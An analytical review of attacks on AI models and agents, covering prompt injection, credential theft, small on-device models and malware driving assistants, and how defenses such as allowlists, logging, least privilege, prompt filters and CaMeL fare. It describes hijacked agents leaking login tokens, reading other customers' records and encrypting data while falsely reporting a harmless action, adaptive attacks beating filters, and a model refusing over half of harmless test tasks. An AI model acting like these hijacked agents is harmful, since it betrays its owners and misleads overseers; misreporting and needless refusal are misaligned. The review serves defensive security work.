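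Attackers have good alternatives to hijacking a more capable model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, puts the open-weight model GLM-5 5.7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The time horizon, or the length of task that models can handle, took the same 5.7 months to double. An attacker with GLM-5 could therefore expect to handle tasks about half as long, or roughly an hour and a half of expert work instead of three hours. An attacker might well accept this disadvantage in return for a model that nobody can take away. The worm that Guan and colleagues built was designed around such a model.

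Talos studied logs that AI tools had kept while people used them for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. Most of the criminals got commercial models to help without sophisticated tricks. But one Spanish-speaking attacker ran into refusals while looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, and switched to a model without safety restrictions. The attacker's agent then broke into several apps and copied a database of more than 1,300 users from at least one of them.

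Hijacking a victim's model would have been a poor way to get around those refusals, because a victim's copy of a commercial model has usually had the same safety training as the attacker's and may refuse the same request. An attacker who mainly wants a model that complies is better off with an unrestricted model of their own.

Anthropic's records suggest that attackers get much of their help from AI before they have a victim. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. A hijacked model inside that network couldn't have helped write the malware that first got the attacker in.

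Because everyone in the sample had their own access to Claude, it can't show how often hijackers ask a victim's model for help during an intrusion. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all malicious users.

The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Requests to look up a victim's user accounts and to automate data theft became more common, while requests to develop tools became less common. If attackers are using AI more after they break into a network, a model already inside it could become more attractive to them.

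The highest-scoring attacker in the study used its own access to Claude, not a hijacked model. It was the group behind an espionage campaign that compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks, no more than some low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues concluded that it stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Someone who hijacks an assistant may have to build similar software or make do with the tools the victim has connected to it.

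The two companies seem to disagree about how much the attacker's skill matters. Talos concluded that skill largely determines what people achieve with AI. One novice it described had access to nearly 2,000 hacked Android TVs but repeatedly got stuck trying to build an attack tool. In Anthropic's data, technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of an account's risk score (r = 0.28), which would account for about 8% of the variation.

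Both findings could be correct, since Talos judged how well people's projects worked and Anthropic's score includes an attacker's intentions and potential harm. Talos gives few examples, but they are more relevant to what a model adds. They suggest that a strong hijacked model wouldn't make every intruder effective. It would probably help experienced intruders more, because they would notice when the model made a mistake.

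### A small model brought along

An attacker could also carry a small model into the victim's system, and would then not need a provider or have to guess what the victim has installed. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a model might direct an attack. The researchers ran a model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary hardware, without building an implant, and had it attack a practice machine that is vulnerable by design. A controller program scanned the machine and ranked the likely openings.

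Across three runs, the model completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%). It succeeded with only two services, the same two each time. For both services, the scan pointed directly to the right action. The model did badly when it had to infer the next step, and after a failure it often tried much the same thing again.

The model may have contributed little even to the 10.9%. The controller had already ranked one of the two openings highest, and You and colleagues didn't run the controller without the model for comparison. They acknowledge that a program with fixed rules would plausibly have achieved both successes. The model's training data may also have included published solutions, because people have used this practice machine for teaching since 2010.

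You et al. argue that a one-in-ten success rate could still be dangerous, because an automated attack costs almost nothing to repeat. This argument would be stronger if the failures had been random, but repeating the same attack on the same machine would apparently have produced the same two successes. Trying thousands of different machines would find those with similarly easy openings, but an ordinary scanner can find them too.

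The study used one small model, so others may do better, and small models are improving. For now, though, a capable hijacked model has a clearer advantage over a small model than over the attacker's other alternatives. This advantage matters when the attacker's program can't contact a better model over the internet, for example because the victim blocks unknown connections. A strong model that the victim runs for its own staff would then be very valuable to the attacker. Where outside connections work, the attacker can usually send the difficult questions to a model of their own.

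### Credentials or intelligence

Some commentators argue that attackers don't want an agent's intelligence at all. The subtitle of *Claude Code, Copilot and Codex all got hacked* is "Every attacker went for the credential, not the model." The article describes nine months of attacks on AI coding tools and finds that in each one, an agent held a credential and used it to log in to a live system without human involvement.

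The "attackers" in the article were six teams of security researchers who disclosed flaws, so it provides no direct evidence of what criminals want. Researchers have good reason to look for exposed credentials, because a company will acknowledge a stolen key as a clear security failure and fix it. The company may not consider it a flaw when a model does useful work for the wrong person, as AI Now found with "Friendly Fire".

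Other cases support the argument better. In the Nx attack, stolen GitHub tokens exposed more than a hundred times as many valid secrets as the assistants' searches found. In the Black Hat demonstrations, the target was the keys that the agents held. VentureBeat lists seven kinds of failure in developer tools over two days in May 2026, including an editor extension that stole credentials and an editor that stored them insecurely. Only one of the seven, prompt injection against automated agents, clearly required a model to follow an attacker's instructions.

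Attackers who steal a credential may want to use the capabilities of the model it gives access to, as the thieves in LLMjacking usually do. Counting such a theft as evidence that attackers don't care about models would be misleading.

Attackers can also use a model's intelligence to find credentials, as they did with the malicious Trivy add-on of February 2026. Pillar Security attributes the campaign to an AI agent known as hackerbot-claw. The agent broke into the Trivy project's automation, stole the credentials needed to publish the add-on, and used it to direct victims' own assistants to search for passwords and keys. The attacker's agent did the difficult work of breaking in, and the victims' assistants did the local searching because they were already on the right computers.

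Pillar exaggerates when it says a single prompt replaced "millions of lines of sophisticated exploit code". The ordinary code in the Nx malware collected most of what the attacker got, and it was far shorter than that.

One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine changing the model's ability and its permissions one at a time. If the attack would work just as well with a weaker model that had the same permissions, as seems true of the planted file in the downloads folder, the attacker is mainly exploiting access. If the attack would still be worthwhile after the owner removed all the model's permissions, as in most LLMjacking, the attacker is mainly exploiting the model's ability. By this test, the credentials explanation fits most attacks on coding agents so far.

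Capability and access each make the other more valuable to an attacker, so capability matters most in the agents with the widest access. Suppose a better model raises the chance of completing a theft from 30% to 90%. If the agent can reach $1,000 worth of data, the improvement adds $600 to the attacker's expected gain. If it can reach $1 million worth, the same improvement adds $600,000.

### Which model makes the better target

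An attacker choosing between a weak model that obeys often and a strong one that rarely does has to weigh these factors together. Suppose the weaker model obeys in 8.5% of attempts and the stronger one in 0.5%. These are the highest and lowest success rates from the Gray Swan contest, used here as a realistic spread, although the contest results didn't show that capability explained the difference. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the weaker model then completes 30% of the attacker's tasks and the stronger one 90%.

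Weaker model: 8.5% × 30% = 2.55%

Stronger model: 0.5% × 90% = 0.45%

The weaker model is the better target unless the stronger one can reach about 5.7 times as much value. Even if the stronger model completed every task, it would still have to reach 5.1 times as much, because the attacker's main problem is getting it to obey.

A harder task could reverse the result. If the weaker model completed fewer than about 5.3% of the attacker's tasks, the stronger one would be the better target even with the same reach. Time horizons suggest that models differ most on long tasks, so an attacker with an ambitious plan has more reason to target a strong one.

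Repeated attempts also strengthen the case for targeting the stronger model. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one complete success would be 99.4% for the weaker model and 59.4% for the stronger, so the stronger model would need to reach only about 1.7 times as much to offset its lower chance of success. Attempts aren't really independent, though. In the contest, the weaker model was hijacked at least once in 37 scenarios and the stronger in 13, which suggests a ratio closer to three for an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed.

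Owners could easily create a difference of that size. An agent that can open a company's mail, documents and source code may reach far more than six times as much as one confined to a single project.

The calculation changes again if the attacker needs the hijacked model only to hand over a key and can use their own model for the rest. Suppose the weaker model always hands over the key once it obeys the attacker, and the attacker's model then finishes the attack 90% of the time. The chance of success per attempt with the weaker model rises from 2.55% to 7.65%, which is 17 times the stronger model's 0.45%. But if the key works only on the victim's machine, or the provider cancels it quickly, the attacker has to rely on the hijacked model to do the work.

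## Which defenses against fileless attacks carry over

Most of the standard defenses against living off the land have a counterpart for AI models. Those that limit what software can reach carry over better than those that try to recognize an attack, because a model takes its instructions in ordinary language and may do a different job every hour.

| Traditional defense | Counterpart for a model | Evidence from the cases | Verdict |
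|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlisting | Permitting only named tools and operations, and removing models nobody uses | Two Chrome policies blocked Gemini Nano completely | Carries over |
| Restricted modes | Sandboxes and folder limits | Folder limits stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's interactions in the Nx attack | Carries over for local files, weakly for agents with logins elsewhere |
| Detailed logs | Records of prompts and tool calls | Symantec's decoy recorded an attack agent's full instructions | Carries over |
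| Behavioral baselines | Records of what each agent normally does | Hijacked agents in staged attacks used their own logins and approved tools | Carries over weakly |
| Least privilege | Narrow permissions for each agent | The keys that agents held made the Black Hat attacks serious | Carries over |
| Network limits | Closing exposed model servers and restricting agents' connections | The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which developers need | Carries over for exposed servers, weakly elsewhere |
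| Scanning for known malware | Lists of known malicious prompts | The Nx attacker reworded the request at least twice within hours | Fails |
| Scanning scripts as they run | Filters that judge whether a text contains an attack | Skilled attackers got past all the filters in a large test | Carries over weakly |

### Limits on tools and folders

An allowlist of programs does little against a hijacked agent, because the owner has already approved the agent. An allowlist of the operations the agent may carry out is more useful. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, a security vendor's guide to defending agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets in a database and needs to read tickets and change their priority. A program placed between the agent and the database can allow those operations and reject everything else, even if planted text has led the agent to attempt it.

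Progent, a research tool, enforces rules of this sort on an agent's tool calls. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested it and nine other defenses against an automated attacker that kept rewriting its planted text. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% with Progent. Progent lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so attacks on a current leading model would probably succeed much less often even with no defense.

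Allowlists for agents have the same weakness as allowlists for Windows programs: some approved tools can do almost anything. A coding agent usually needs a command line, and once the owner allows that, the allowlist can block little else. The agent in the downloads folder tried to install a package, which coding agents routinely do.

Limits on the model's tools also don't help when the attacker supplies the tools. In the Gemini Nano experiment, the intruder's script opened the files itself and used the model only to select them. The reliable defense there was to remove the model, because a computer with no local model is immune to this kind of attack, as Oesch and colleagues point out.

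The evidence on sandboxes looks contradictory at first. Gemini's folder limits were among the few things that stopped the Nx searches, even though the malware had started the assistant in a mode that skips approvals. But TrendAI lists container isolation, a common form of sandbox, among the defenses that don't work.

Both can be right, because a sandbox protects only what is outside it. The Nx malware targeted secrets all over the disk, and the folder limit kept Gemini away from them. In TrendAI's demonstrations, the attacker wanted data from a database the agent was supposed to use. The agent could damage that database from inside any container, because the agent's owner had given it a login.

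### Logs of prompts and tool calls

A log of prompts may contain the attacker's goal in plain English, as Symantec's decoy showed. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, along with its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably need to refine their planted text, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack before it works.

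TrendAI recommends also recording the text that triggered each call. A database's own log shows that the agent changed a record, but not that a stranger's support ticket led it to do so. Companies may have to set up this logging themselves, because the software that connects agents to databases doesn't necessarily include it.

The record of what an agent did has to come from the software around the model, because a hijacked agent's own account can't be trusted. In one of TrendAI's demonstrations, planted text led an agent to encrypt every customer's email address in a database. The agent then reported that it had updated the priority of the latest ticket.

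When an agent asks a person to approve an operation, TrendAI advises showing the reviewer the actual operation and the number of records it would change, because planted text can also shape the agent's description. It also recommends asking for approval only for unusual operations, such as changing a whole table at once. This partly addresses AI Now's worry that people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them, although TrendAI didn't test how reviewers behave.

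Prompt logs are usually more attractive to steal than command logs because they can contain everything employees typed and every document the agent read. For an on-device model, the company also has to collect the log from a computer that the intruder may control. The standard advice to copy each log entry to another server immediately is therefore just as important for prompts as for commands.

### Why behavioral baselines weaken

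An intruder with a stolen password may log in from an unusual country or at three in the morning, but a hijacked agent runs on its usual machine, at its usual times, under its own account. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes an agent that copies a company's login tokens from a database into a public comment on a support ticket. Every step uses the agent's own login and approved tools, so Park argues that conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag.

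An agent's legitimate work also varies much more than older software's. A payroll program sends the same few requests to the same database every month. An office assistant may summarize one contract in the morning and search five years of email in the afternoon, both at its user's request. A model may even take different steps when given the same request twice. TrendAI calls baselines "operationally brittle" because they treat this harmless variation as a warning sign.

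Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when agents run many sessions. Suppose a company's agents run 2,000 sessions a day and the monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would get 20 false alarms a day. If an attacker hijacked one session every 100 days, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for every real attack.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by ITPro, 68% of respondents said they couldn't accurately distinguish agents' activity from people's. If an agent works through an employee's account, a baseline for that account mixes the activity of both. Giving each agent its own account would fix this part of the problem.

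Park's claim that there is nothing to flag seems too strong for an agent with a narrow job. A ticket-sorting agent that posts login tokens in public is doing something it has never done before, and a company that records the right details could notice. The company may find it hard to learn what is normal for such an agent from its past behavior, but can fairly easily define it from the job description.

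TrendAI recommends this second approach. Its rules raise an alarm if, for example, an agent reads a table outside its area or makes far more tool calls than one task should need. It also suggests planting fake records, such as a fake access key, that no legitimate task would involve. Any agent that reads one sets off an alarm, whatever wording the attacker used to hijack it.

These methods suit narrow agents better than general ones, because an assistant that searches every document for its user would also find the fake key in normal use. The proposals are sensible, but TrendAI, which sells security products, published no detection rates for its rules or fake records.

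### Least privilege and network limits

Least privilege carries over well because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the attack. But Park argues that ordinary access controls don't help, because they determine which tables an agent can open but not which rows it can read within them.

But the later part of the same series concedes that table permissions would have stopped the theft of the login tokens. The company in Park's story had made the old mistake of giving its agent too much access. An agent that sorts tickets has no reason to read that table, so the owner could have applied the long-established remedy of denying access to it.

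In another of TrendAI's demonstrations, an agent that extracts details from customers' passport images needs access to the passport table. Hidden text in one image made it read other customers' records as well. Limiting the agent to the current customer's row would have prevented this, whatever instructions the hidden text contained.

TrendAI also suggests dividing the work between two agents, one that can only read and one that can only write. The reader can send the writer only a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3. An attacker who hijacks the reader can then give a ticket the wrong priority, but can't pass the writer an instruction to encrypt the customer list.

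David C relays an even simpler rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. But the rule would also prevent an assistant from adding a stranger's invitation to its user's calendar, which is the sort of task people want an assistant to do.

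For a stolen model key, the nearest equivalent is a spending cap, the opposite of the automatic top-ups that some OpenCode users had.

Network limits work very well at keeping strangers from sending requests to a company's model server, because the company can block connections to it from the internet. They work less well when stolen data leaves through a service the company needs, as it did in the Nx attack. In Park's example, the tokens ended up on the company's own support site, so even strict rules about outside connections would have made no difference.

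Dividing a network into parts also protects less if an agent has logins on both sides, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can use its permitted connections instead of having to break through the boundary. Network rules can't stop an intruder from using an on-device model.

### Prompt filters against attackers who adapt

Antivirus companies could once keep up with malware by collecting samples. David C and TrendAI both warn against doing the same with malicious prompts, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. A learned filter, a separate model trained on many examples to judge whether a piece of text contains an attack, is more promising.

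*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, including four such filters. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defense, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants.

Adapted attacks defeated most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, and defenses other than filters did no better. One of these, which trained the model itself to resist planted instructions, allowed only 2% of the attacks in a standard test but 96% of the adapted ones.

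These attackers' search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a criminal normally wouldn't see, and they could use a lot of computing power. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker less help, allowing only six rounds of revision and telling it only whether each attempt had worked. With GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time, compared with zero for a standard attack that didn't adapt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 4.6% of the time.

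PIGuard therefore makes attacks harder, but how much harder depends on the attacker's resources and the model it protects. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by a quarter to a half on every model, because the filters also removed harmless text that the agents needed. Progent gave better protection than either filter on GPT-4o-mini and reduced task completion much less.

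Filters did worst when the user told the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list from a web page, the legitimate instructions come from the page too, so an attacker can add an item that looks like all the others. Against the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on tasks like this and 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task. Users can reduce the risk a little by making their requests more specific.

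A filter that checks only web pages and documents would have missed the Nx malware's request, because the malware gave it to the assistant as if it came from the user.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, much as antivirus software is. A filter that takes little compute and rarely blocks harmless text is therefore worth using, but having one doesn't justify giving an agent more access.

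### Designs that keep planted text from choosing actions

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a design that takes the choice of actions away from the model that reads untrusted text. None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested did this.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized, and emails the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program. An attacker who plants text in the notes can ruin the summary but can't add a step that emails a stranger, because the model that wrote the program never receives the notes.

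In 2023, Willison had suggested separating the two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that separation isn't enough because an attacker might change the data used in the steps without changing the steps themselves, for example by altering an address that the agent looks up. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and permitted uses, and checks the labels before every tool call. The labels serve a similar purpose to the tokens that Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler in 1988.

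Because the protection is outside the model, it doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. But according to *From Models to Services* (2026), such designs can't handle tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted data. For example, nobody can write the program for a reasonable request like "Read this customer's email and do what they need" before reading the email.

In 2026, Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses, including one of their own, and found CaMeL the most effective overall. It also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

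In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent assigns work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 attempts. These attacks all succeeded because one agent included retrieved text in its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. When the researchers made the agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

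In tests on 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Sending instructions and data separately lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average across the five models. The smaller loss for the strongest models suggests that the loss may shrink as models get better at planning without seeing the data.

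But the strongest models also gained the least protection from CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Fable 5 and 0% on GPT-5.5. On these figures alone, adding CaMeL to a GPT-5.5 agent would reduce its useful work for no benefit.

The attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested didn't adapt to GPT-5.5, and they warn that finding zero successful attacks may not mean the model can resist a more determined attacker. The results from Nasr and colleagues support this warning. Whether CaMeL is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad one successful attack would be. Losing 13 tasks in 100 might be acceptable for an agent that can make payments, but not for one that tidies up meeting notes.

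*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that CoDA, another agent of this kind, allowed no successful attacks even when the attacker could adapt. But the researchers gave it an ideal policy for each task, stating what the task required. In a real company, a person or a model would have to write those policies, and a mistake could let an attack through or block legitimate work.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model can't know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a long plan with branches for different situations. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for simpler agents that use CaMeL. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add new steps, but could mislead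 the model that reads the screen into taking the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

### Whether prompt injection can ever be fixed

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated in the model itself, so he recommends safeguards outside the model that make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

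He fears that adding AI to most software will lead to a wave of breaches like the earlier attacks on databases through web forms. Developers knew about those attacks in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection. It took a decade of leaks before safer defaults became normal.

Companies can't rely on training alone to solve the problem. Newer models seem to resist more attacks, judging by the figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, but a low success rate isn't enough when an attacker can keep trying. Training against known attacks also gave little protection once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. TrendAI reproduced its database encryption attack on six models from three companies, and concluded that new models fix particular vulnerabilities but not the whole class.

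CaMeL is a better reply because its design assumes the model can be confused and limits the resulting harm. The version that sends instructions and data separately closely resembles the fix web developers use for databases. David C himself cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design, so this reply refines his argument more than it disputes it.

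Separating commands from form contents takes a web developer almost no work, and the website can still do everything it did before. An agent protected by CaMeL, however, can no longer do some tasks, including many of the open-ended ones that make agents attractive. David C's conclusion therefore seems right for general-purpose agents, but it is a little too pessimistic for an agent with a narrow job whose steps the owner can fix in advance, because the design can then rule out some attacks completely.

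### The Oak Ridge proposals

Oesch and colleagues proposed six defenses against intruders who use a model on the victim's own computer. They did not test any of these defenses in their paper, but others have since tested something similar to three of them.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Log requests to the model and block malicious ones | Nasr and colleagues and Ma and colleagues got past filters of this kind, though not on on-device models |
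| Log the model's output and block code that uses tools such as PowerShell | No measurements in the paper |
| Raise an alarm at unusual use, such as many requests for code | No measurements in the paper; TrendAI considers baselines brittle for agents |
| Give the model only the tools it needs | Progent greatly reduced successful attacks on agents in Ma and colleagues' tests |
| Let users turn off code generation | Fleshman and Lucas blocked Gemini Nano by turning off the whole model |
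| Share rules for recognizing misuse, as defenders do for network attacks | No measurements in the paper; SentinelLABS found malware by searching for AI keys and prompts |

The filters and Progent were tested against planted text, but the Oak Ridge intruder gives the model instructions directly, so the test results don't fully carry over. Limiting the model's tools would not have stopped the Oak Ridge demonstration, because the model only wrote code and the intruder's script ran it.

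Turning off code generation fits that attack much better. It makes the model useless to the intruder without affecting, for example, an accountant who uses it locally to summarize documents. But the intruder must not be able to change the setting. If the user's account controls it, an intruder in that account may be able to turn code generation back on.

Blocking generated code that uses PowerShell has a similar advantage for people who never need such code, but it would be a nuisance for administrators, who might reasonably ask a model to write it several times a day. The shared rules could be the most useful proposal in the long run, since SentinelLABS has already used a similar search to find malware. But as with prompt filters, an attacker can reword a request once a rule becomes public.

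### Refusal

Unlike PowerShell, a model can refuse, as Wiz found that Claude did in almost a quarter of its interactions with the Nx malware.

A model's refusal is less dependable than a permission restriction. Park asks who wins if a model refuses nine times out of ten, and the answer depends on what the attacker wants. The Nx attacker had more than a thousand victims and could accept many failures. A 90% refusal rate would matter much more to an intruder with one chance at one company, especially if the failed attempts are logged and someone reads the log.

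An owner can also lose this defense without noticing. Oesch and colleagues group local models by how much deception an attacker needs to get their help: sophisticated deception, simple deception, or, for models without safety training, none. They advise companies to treat an unrestricted model as a security risk, like an unnecessary administration tool. Even a cautious model may not refuse to list files or sort documents, and an intruder often needs nothing more.

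Refusal offers no protection when the attack doesn't go through the model, as with the startup commands that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm added to some assistants' settings.

Making models refuse more often can also make them refuse harmless tasks. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with prompt injection, so it may be less cautious in an ordinary office. Attackers can also exploit caution, as the operators of Mini Shai-Hulud tried to do with AI-based scanners.

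### Monitoring and cancellation by a provider

A company that runs a model for its customers can monitor how they use it and cut off anyone who abuses it. Nobody can do this with PowerShell, which runs without needing Microsoft's approval. Each victim sees only one suspicious request, but a model provider may also be able to see the same request arriving from hundreds of accounts.

Cancellation works best against stolen keys, such as those from the OpenCode breach, which Anthropic revoked within about two days. It works less well when malware calls an assistant on the victim's computer, because the requests come from a real customer, on their usual machine, and canceling the account would cut off the victim along with the attacker. A provider could instead block individual requests if it recognized them in time. The Nx malware ran as soon as somebody installed the package, so a response within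 two days would have been too late for most victims.

Fleshman and Lucas point out that an on-device model has no provider that could watch for abuse or cancel access. A vendor can still change the model in a later update, but it can't cut off an individual intruder's access.

A company that runs its own model server has no outside provider monitoring the server for abuse, so it has to do the monitoring itself. It can stop the abuse at once by taking the server offline, but it may not know that the server is open to the internet.
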